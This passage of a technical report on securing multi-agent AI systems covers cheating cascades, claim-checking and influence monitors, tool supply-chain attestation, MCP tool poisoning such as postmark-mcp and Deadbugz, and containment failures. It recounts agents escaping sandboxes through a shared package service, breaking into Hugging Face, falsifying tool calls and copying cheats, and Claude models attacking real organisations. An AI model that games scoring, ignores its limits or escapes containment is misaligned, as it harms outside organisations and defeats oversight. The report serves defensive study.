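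Warnings worked well if they came early. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to two after a second warning. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often such cheating starts in practice. In one experiment, however, 33% of agents cheated without a planted example in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a statement in the agents' instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

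At the shop, an agent might get around a refund cap by splitting the payment. If a shared log marked each part as successful, other agents might copy the method.

### Limiting what a message can carry

Reid and colleagues most strongly recommend the structured handoff, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. The shop's ticket agent could send an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list such as "damaged" or "late". If a hostile ticket claimed that staff had approved refunds for everyone, the message would have no field for that claim unless it included one for free-text notes.

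Fixed fields also let software detect missing information, so it can stop a request with no order number. But they do not ensure that the values are correct. If an agent writes 5521 instead of 5512, the number is still well formed, so the gateway has to check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

The main argument for structured handoffs is that agents often misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination. That figure does not show how many of those failures the agents would have avoided by using handoffs with fixed fields.

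**Labels of origin** record where information came from. In the AI Village, a label could have shown that Claude Sonnet had created the file itself without basing it on any list. Software rather than the agent should write the label, because an agent that invents a fact can also invent its source.

A label is a weak control if only the next model reads it. When Vaid told GPT-4.1 agents that the shared record was for information only, their cheating rate fell from 86% to 80%. Labels are more useful when software enforces a rule based on them. For example, Agenra can require a value to come from one designated lookup.

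**Limits on who may message whom** reduce the ways an error can spread. If the shop's workers communicate only through a coordinator, one worker's mistake is less likely to reach the others. But the coordinator's mistakes may reach everyone, so its messages need the strictest checks. Shared files count as messages too. In the AI Village, agents picked up a false belief from the empty file after finding it themselves, without anyone sending it to them.

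### Checking claims at each handoff

Xie and colleagues built software that sits between agents and checks their messages:

1. It splits each message into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed.
3. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns contradictions to the sender, with evidence, for correction.
4. It marks the remaining claims as uncertain. The fastest setting forwards these with a warning, while the strictest tries to verify them all against outside evidence.

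If the sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the software eventually removes it and lets the rest of the message through.

The researchers tested the software on three frameworks with false claims of varying persuasiveness. The final result was free of the false claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest. When agents instead reviewed their own messages before sending them, the figure was 32%. Some combinations of framework and claim type fell well below these averages, and in one the figure for the fastest setting was only 58%. The strictest setting used nearly three times as many tokens per usable result as the fastest.

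In a further test, the researchers switched off parts of the software. When it could detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2% with no protection. A monitor therefore needs to be able to block messages.

Blocking too much can also make results unusable. Another system, which judged whole messages and replaced the unsafe ones with a placeholder, kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both clean and usable. Splitting messages into claims lets the rest of the work continue.

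These checks need a reliable source to compare claims with. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for the tests and did not test attackers who adapt to the software. The shop can compare an order's price with its database, but it has no record that shows whether a kettle was already broken when it arrived.

### Why a safety lead helped more than mutual critique

Checking each message can still miss a failure of the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

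The teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about 5 for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points.

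The researchers tried having coders review each other's work, giving each coder a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably help either.

The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This evidence is limited because the model that classified the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

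In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to edit any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level of safety on both tasks, though one model still fell 8 points short on the news task. Naming a safety lead without writing the specification gave less consistent results. All the tests used Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

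Unlike a reviewer, a safety lead has both a duty to test the whole system and the authority to fix it. That authority also means the lead can do more damage if it goes wrong itself. The shop could compromise by making one agent responsible for ensuring that the right customer gets the right amount, and letting it stop refunds but not issue them. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test such a limited role.

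### Detecting a cascade and cutting off its source

A cascade may be easier to detect from the pattern of influence between agents than from any single message. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov et al., 2026) presents a monitor that looks for this pattern during attacks. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history does. It does this for messages, shared memory, tool results and the way agents carry out their actions.

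Agents in a busy team can strongly influence each other even when nothing is wrong. CASPIAN therefore looks for influence that is growing while a second pattern of influence becomes nearly as strong as the main one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that agents are reinforcing each other along several routes. If the pattern changes sharply or spreads across several channels, CASPIAN can raise an alarm immediately. Otherwise, it waits to see whether the change lasts.

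With the thresholds set so that 5% of harmless runs caused a false alarm, CASPIAN detected 87% of attacks on teams built with AutoGen, a common framework, and caught 79% within five turns. Filters that looked for malicious text in single messages detected 28–36%. Across all four frameworks tested, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks, but 61% when it could monitor only messages. A monitor for the shop's agents should therefore cover their shared notes and tool results as well as their messages.

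A 5% false-alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If ten of the shop's next 1,000 runs involved an attack, the monitor would catch about nine of them and raise about 50 false alarms. The monitor is therefore better suited to pausing agents for a quick check than to shutting them down permanently. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test attackers who try to avoid producing the pattern.

To cut off the right agent, the shop has to find where the failure began. The agent with the most visibly wrong output may only be repeating another agent's error. CASPIAN correctly identified the origin in 73–86% of the successful attacks it detected, depending on the framework and benchmark. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in each team and tested whether a version of REPA could find it. It did so 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that measured only how much each agent's own behaviour had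 changed.

Stopping the agent where a failure began does not remove what it has already spread. The shop would have to block the agent's messages, cancel its keys and quarantine anything it had written to shared files or memory. It would also have to deal with any agents that had already read the material.

Replacing those agents may work better than correcting them. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% rate among agents that had never seen a cheat. Notes can also contain false claims, so the shop should check them before giving them to the replacement.

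## Attestation of tools and their supply chain

Replacing a misled agent does little good if the tool that misled it is still connected. Gateways and sandboxes limit the damage a tool can do, but they don't show whether the installed tool is the intended one or whether someone has altered it.

Agents depend on several things that other people make:

- **Packages** are bundles of reusable code that developers download from public services such as npm and PyPI.
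- **MCP servers** can be local, meaning a package that runs on the shop's own computers, or remote, meaning a service that another company runs.
- **Plugins** add features to the harness, and often combine tools, settings and code.
- **Skills** are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them.
- **Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a shop downloads as files if it runs the model itself.

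Anthropic points out that every outside resource may contain code that does harm when it runs and text that acts as a prompt injection when the model reads it. Checking signatures and pinning versions addresses the first risk but not the second.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, always gives 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing a single letter in the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the shop records a tool's hash on Monday, it can compute the hash again on Friday to check whether the file has changed. But a hash does not identify who made the file, and an attacker who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it.

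A digital signature ties the file to a key. The maker keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The maker signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The shop still has to know whose public key it has, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything.

Provenance is a record of how someone made a piece of software, including the source code and the build process, which turns source code into an installable package. It helps to detect a package that does not match its published source. Three open projects cover different parts of the job:

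- **in-toto** defines the form of the statement. Version 1 of its format has a subject, which gives a file's name and hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about that file. Provenance is one kind of predicate, and a test report could be another.
- **Sigstore** handles signing without a long-lived private key. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for about ten minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where companies can look for signatures they did not make.
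- **SLSA**, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far a user can trust the provenance. SLSA relies on in-toto's specification, alongside its own, for the definitions of its statements.

Version 1.2 of the guidelines, in SLSA's *Build*, sets four levels:

| Build level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, though forging the record is trivial |
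| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also separates builds and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

These levels cover only the build. Version 1.2 has a separate track for the source code, because a secure platform can still build harmful code.

### One tool, from source code to gateway

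Suppose the delivery company offers its parcel-tracking tool as a package that the shop can run itself. A full check would work like this:

1. A developer at the delivery company changes the code. The company's repository saves the result as a version with its own identifier.
2. A hosted build platform fetches that version, builds the package and computes its hash.
3. The platform writes an in-toto statement that links the hash to the repository, the version and the build process. It signs the statement through Sigstore.
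4. The company publishes the package and the statement together.
5. The shop's gateway downloads both, computes the package's hash and compares it with the one in the statement. It checks the signature, and then checks that the build platform, repository and version are the ones the shop's staff approved.
6. If everything matches, the gateway starts the tool. Otherwise it refuses.

The statement must be compared with approved values, because an attacker can write a malicious tool, build it on the same platform and receive a valid statement that names the attacker's repository. The gateway will reject the tool only if someone has specified that parcel tracking must come from the delivery company's repository.

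The statement also covers only one package. If the tool loads 40 others when it starts, the shop needs evidence about each of them.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A tool that passes attestation has a known signer, source and build, but its code may still be harmful, because the build platform signs what the developer gives it without checking what the code does.

A tool's output may also be unsafe to read. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then, working as its maker intended, loads a hostile document from somebody's project into the model's context.

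A skill can contain both scripts and written instructions that the agent follows. A hash covers both, so comparing hashes reveals any change to either. A signature identifies who signed the skill, but it doesn't show that the instructions are safe.

Signing model weights has a similar limit. A signature can show that the shop's copy matches the developer's release, but nobody can predict everything a model will do by inspecting its weights. With a hosted model, the shop has no file to check. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models through a hosting service and noted that eight had names without a date, so the same name could later refer to an updated model.

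### The fake Postmark tool

In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported what researchers described as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. A developer unconnected with Postmark, a service that sends email for businesses, had copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

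Based on 1,500 downloads a week, Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day. Paubox, another email company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package left npm. Many of those downloads may have been of earlier, harmless versions, so the real damage was probably well below Koi's estimate.

An attestation rule requiring the package to come from Postmark's own repository and build process would have blocked every version, including the bad one. Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so no package on npm could have met that rule. A rule that accepted any valid signature would not have stopped the bad version, because the developer controlled the package and could have signed it.

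Version pinning, which means installing one approved version until someone approves another, would have given partial protection. An organization that had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have installed the harmful line, and anyone who compared the two versions before updating would have had very little new code to read.

Other controls would have had difficulty stopping the hidden copies. A gateway in front of the server would have received an ordinary request to send an email, because the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. Restricting the server's network access to Postmark would not have helped either, since the copies went out as normal email through Postmark.

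The developer soon deleted the package from npm, but copies remained on users' computers. A signature on a bad version stays valid even after the problem is discovered, so the shop also needs a current list of known malicious packages. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in one such public list, appeared nine days after the bad version's release.

### Why a tool's description matters

An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, so rewording a description can change what the agent does. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that a client adds these descriptions to the model's context when it connects to a server, so the server can influence the model before anyone calls one of its tools.

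Even an innocent edit to a tool's description can change when an agent calls the tool. Suppose the delivery company changes its tool's description from "finds a parcel" to "use this first for any complaint about an order". The code stays the same, but the shop's agent may start tracking parcels for customers whose kettles arrived broken.

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description or schema. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, because the model may follow the instructions using a different tool that the organization trusts. Blocking calls to the suspicious tool is therefore not enough.

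Human review of tool descriptions can fail too. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that some text may be invisible on a reviewer's screen but still reach the model. Reviewers therefore need to see exactly what the model will receive.

### How often tool poisoning works

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) contains 1,348 attack test cases built from 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% at worst. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they followed instructions better.

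Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test counted the calls they requested without running them. Shaikh and Montaruli's test, run in July 2026, used newer models and executed the calls. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, through 11 agent frameworks and one direct connection. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid tests, but the rate varied enormously by model:

| Model | Successful attacks |
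|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models resisted attacks far better than older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so upgrading a model may not improve its resistance. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but still carried it out.

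The researchers confirmed that the planted secret reached their server in 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful. In more than half of the rest, the agent called a stand-in tool that could not transmit anything, so the low number is a poor guide to how many real attacks would leak data. The scenarios came from published techniques, which some models' training data may have included, and nobody adapted them to a particular model.

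The choice of framework made much less difference. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that deliberately checked tool descriptions or compared them with earlier versions. One framework did better by accident because it refused to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which a malicious server reused a trusted tool's name. A gateway could easily adopt the same rule.

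Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording is only a partial defence. The researchers' own scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely included instructions on when to use a related tool.

*TRUSTDESC*, a proposal summarised in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), generates a tool's description from its code instead of using the one its author wrote. This could work for a local tool, but a shop normally cannot access a remote tool's code.

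### Changes after approval

Anthropic distinguishes sharply between local and remote tools. An organization can read a local tool's code, pin its version and know that the file will not change, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the organization approves it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to pin tool descriptions, so a server may behave differently after an audit.

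*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an August 2026 case in which a malicious server offered to format and summarise text. Someone used a single GitHub account to propose adding the server to other people's projects, making 23 requests within 74 minutes. The server returned harmless tool descriptions at first. After a few ordinary calls, it returned new descriptions with instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user.

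None of the 23 requests had gone through GitHub's merge process when Fogel's team reviewed them, and Fogel reports no confirmed thefts. The case is good evidence that someone tried this attack, but not that it succeeded.

Provenance would not have exposed the server. Most of the requests pointed to a remote service, so users had no package to check. The account had also published the server's source code, including the part that switched the descriptions. That code matched what the server did, so an attestation linking the two would have been accurate.

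Fingerprinting the tool descriptions would have caught the switch. When staff approve a server, the gateway stores a hash of each tool's name, description and schema. It recomputes the hashes whenever the server sends its tool list. If a hash has changed, the gateway withholds that tool until a person has compared the old and new text. Fogel, Shaikh and Montaruli all recommend a version of this.

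A gateway that compared hashes only when it first connected would have missed the change. The hashes must also cover the other text a server supplies, because the Deadbugz server altered its prompt templates (ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer) as well as its tool descriptions.

Renewed approval takes staff time. If the shop used five servers with ten tools each, and each description changed twice a year, staff would review 100 changes a year, or about two a week. That is manageable if the gateway highlights the changed words. With hundreds of tools, reviewers might start approving changes without reading them, as users do with permission prompts.

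**Signed descriptions** also show who made a change. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign and number each version of a tool's definition. The client would check the signature and ask the user to approve the tool again if the version or content had changed. An impostor could copy the delivery company's description but could not sign it with the company's key.

This does not protect the shop from a dishonest provider, who can sign a harmful description, and it cannot reveal everything that happens on a remote server. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the formal rules for which requests the service accepts, which would expose changes to those rules. But the delivery company could start selling customers' addresses without changing the rules or the description, and every signature would still be valid.

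**Signed admission** applies to the whole server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system in which a server publishes a short signed statement of its identity and the sensitivity of data it may handle. Before the first call, the agent's software checks the signature against a fixed list of trusted keys and confirms that the signer is allowed to vouch for that level of sensitivity.

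The system then applies a separate allowlist of tools. Metere's company wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such statement. Staff therefore registered the server themselves and allowed tools for reading and drafting email. If the server later offered a tool that deleted every message, the agent still could not call it.

Metere acknowledges that an admitted server can still misuse the tools it is allowed to offer, and that the system does not check the content passing through it. The signed statement also leaves out the tools' descriptions, so it would need to be combined with fingerprints. Metere lists a way to withdraw individual statements as future work.

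### Nobody has clearly taken responsibility

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the application should review tool calls rather than rely on change notices that an attacker controls. LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, said its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. Microsoft and the framework company deepset said users are supposed to connect only to servers they trust.

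The objection to notices is sound, since a malicious server can withhold them, but it does not apply to fingerprints, which the gateway computes itself. Microsoft and deepset's position is reasonable for servers the shop wrote, but it leaves the shop to decide which outside servers to trust. The shop will probably have to add the checks at its own gateway.

### What registries check

The official MCP Registry is a public list of servers, still in preview in late November 2026. It mainly checks that a publisher controls the name it uses. The Model Context Protocol project's instructions describe two kinds of proof:

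- A publisher who logs in through GitHub can use a name that begins with that GitHub account. To use an organisation's name, the person must be one of its owners, because ordinary membership is not enough.
- A publisher with a web domain can use a name based on it, after placing a public key in the domain's settings or in a file on its website.

Under these rules, the developer of postmark-mcp could have listed the tool under a personal account but not under Postmark's domain. That restriction helps users who check the full name, but not those who search for "postmark" and install the first result.

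The registry stores information about servers, not their code. Publishers cannot alter the entry for a version once it is public, but a remote server's behaviour can still change because, as StackOne explains, its entry contains only a web address. The delivery company could replace everything behind that address without changing the entry.

The registry's moderators remove malware and spam, but the Model Context Protocol project tells users to assume little or no moderation. The project relies largely on package services such as npm and on other catalogues for further moderation. In 2025 a maintainer told Socket that scanning source code and countering tool poisoning would have to wait until after the registry's first version.

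GitHub runs a curated catalogue that builds on the official MCP registry. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to list their server in the official registry first and then email GitHub to request inclusion. For a server in a Docker container, the publisher also puts the server's registered name inside the package to link it to the registry entry. A listing in GitHub's catalogue therefore requires GitHub's approval as well as proof of identity, but it does not by itself show that anyone has audited the code.

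Anthropic says it keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory, which suits remote tools better than a single check. It advises users to treat anything outside the directory as untrusted and to try it with fake data first. However, a short trial could have missed Deadbugz, because the server behaved normally until the agent had used it a few times. The shop should therefore run the same fingerprint checks during the trial and after it switches to real customers' data.

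## How containment has failed in practice

A tool can pass every check on its origin and still contribute to a failure, because those checks cannot correct a wrong assumption about the surrounding system. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several such failures. In most of them, the damage came through something the designers had trusted, such as an approved address, a settings file, a shared service or an untested network setting.

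### A permitted destination

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can send network traffic only to addresses on an allowlist. The list includes Anthropic's service because Cowork must contact the model to work. Anthropic assumed that traffic to its own service was safe.

Someone outside Anthropic reported an attack that used Claude to steal a user's files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them by uploading the user's other files to Anthropic's service, into the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on its list of approved destinations. Anthropic acknowledges that the data got out even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

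The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as permission to use every function at an address, not as a filter on destinations. Suppose the shop allows its payment company's address so a script can download monthly statements. If that address also accepts refund requests and changes to bank details, the entry allows those too. Allowing five addresses with 30 functions each would give a script access to 150 functions, when it may need only five.

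Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the credential issued for that session, so files can go only to the user's own account. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers because a Cowork request looks the same there as a request from any other customer's software.

A plain allowlist stops some attacks, such as the one in the internal exercise where Claude sent an employee's credentials to an outside address, but it fails when the attacker has an account at an allowed address.

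Anthropic also says that the virtual machine software, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. Attackers have tested the older components for years, so Anthropic focuses its reviews on the newer code around them. OpenAI's incident shows that third-party software can fail too.

### A check that came too late

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. When a developer opens a project folder, Claude Code shows a prompt to confirm that they trust it. The project's settings can make Claude Code run commands automatically, and in the most direct case, Claude Code read those settings during startup, before showing the prompt. A developer who opened a stranger's project only to review it could therefore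 run the stranger's commands without having agreed to trust it.

The false assumption was that files already on the user's computer were safe to process. Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the project before it reads or runs the project's settings. Anthropic advises other designers to treat opening a project, accepting connections from the same computer and loading project settings as they would a request from the internet.

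The shop would make the same mistake if its staff connected an MCP server before reviewing its tool descriptions, because the model would receive the descriptions before anyone had checked them.

### A service that separate sandboxes shared

The cause of OpenAI's May to July 2026 incident was harder to fix than a misplaced check, because the weak point was a service that the company's sandboxes needed.

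In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal package service that could fetch them from the internet. Until early July, many agents also shared a credential that let them both read and write files on the service.

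OpenAI treated the sandboxes as separate because none could contact another directly, but agents left notes for each other in the package service. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. Between July 10 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

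**The warnings began two months earlier.** OpenAI's reconstruction gives these dates:

- **May 8–13:** During training, an agent received a task that depended on online files it could not reach, and tried unsuccessfully to get them through the package service. Days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own.
- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet through the service. At about the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules did not allow.
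- **June 26–27:** Agents gained administrator control of the service. A security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **July 4–5:** Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline.
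- **July 7:** With the service rebuilt, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **July 8:** Agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.

Before the restart, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked the routes it knew about and restricted the requests agents could make. These repairs were sensible, but the sandboxes still depended on one service that could contact the internet, and agents found a new way to use it within about a day.

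OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to the July outage also did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though one team had observed it in May and responders had found it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

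A designer who lists what two compartments share, as the section on bulkheads recommends, should therefore also ask whether agents can leave anything in each shared item that other agents can read, and whether the item can contact anything that the agents cannot. Both were true of the package service.

Clean-up after an incident has to cover the shared service too. On July 19, in a separate run, agents based on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it triggered the alert that led investigators to the whole incident.

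### Tasks that nobody had solved

The agents' tasks gave them a reason to try to escape containment. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

Some of these tasks may be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent with such a target can pass only by cheating. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning, which gave them longer to keep trying.

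Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored answers so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate.

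Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. Extensive records support their counts of agents and messages, but their account of why the agents acted is less certain because they could check only part of the model's analysis by hand.

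In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified what at least one tool call appeared to do, though all the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Both accounts could be correct if those logs are separate from the transcripts. Either way, investigators should have a record that the agents cannot influence, such as a log kept by a gateway outside the sandbox.

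### Protections that OpenAI did not apply

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

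That estimate may overstate the monitors' performance, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make them better at detecting this behaviour. Wider monitoring would also have helped only if someone had acted on the alert, and the staff who investigated June's alert let the evaluation continue.

The models also lacked most of the protections in OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary tests, the rate fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

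Even a hundredfold reduction could leave some agents attacking, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If the reduction applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would remain, and a single agent had started the message board. The real number could be lower, because agents copied and encouraged one another, or higher, because the test did not reproduce the full incident. Product instructions therefore add valuable protection but are a poor substitute for a boundary.

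### An open connection that nobody had checked for

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Three incidents, involving six of those runs, led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

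In each run, Claude had a "capture-the-flag" task, which involves breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the evaluations, had left the connection open, and neither company knew this until the review.

The three models behaved differently:

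- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software on a public package registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's infrastructure.
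- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this does not measure how often a model with an open connection attacks someone. Anthropic included runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in many of them it may never have had the chance.

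The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for a review by METR. It had occurred about seven months earlier, in January, in another set of runs with internet access, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and found no further case of similar severity.

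The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so earlier monitoring would have had plenty of time to work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the harmful software at about its 1,400th. A rule that ended the run at the first unexpected connection would have stopped it well over 1,000 actions before the worst of the damage.

### Verifying that a sandbox is sealed

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, without a process for confirming that the configuration was right. In August, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also applies internally:

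1. By default, the sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the credentials for that service stay outside the sandbox.
2. Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
3. Before the first run, the model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to escape. People supervise it closely, and the attempt takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
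4. The testers confirm that each task has a possible solution.
5. The prompt states which targets, actions and parts of the network are within the exercise.

The second and third steps catch different mistakes. The shop could have its sandbox try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if the attempt succeeded. This test would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's evaluations, but it would not have exposed OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection and the way out led through the package service. A model trying to escape is more likely to find an indirect route, although a failed attempt shows only that one model did not find a way out in the time it had.

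Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if a connection turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and it would give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the company's sandbox software to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

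### Permitted access, used badly

Sealing the sandbox does not help when the agent is supposed to have outside access. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 again had a capture-the-flag task, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute allowed open internet access as standard practice at the time but has since stopped.

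Both that test and the July incidents involved instructions to attack something. The cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 are more relevant to ordinary agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
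- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
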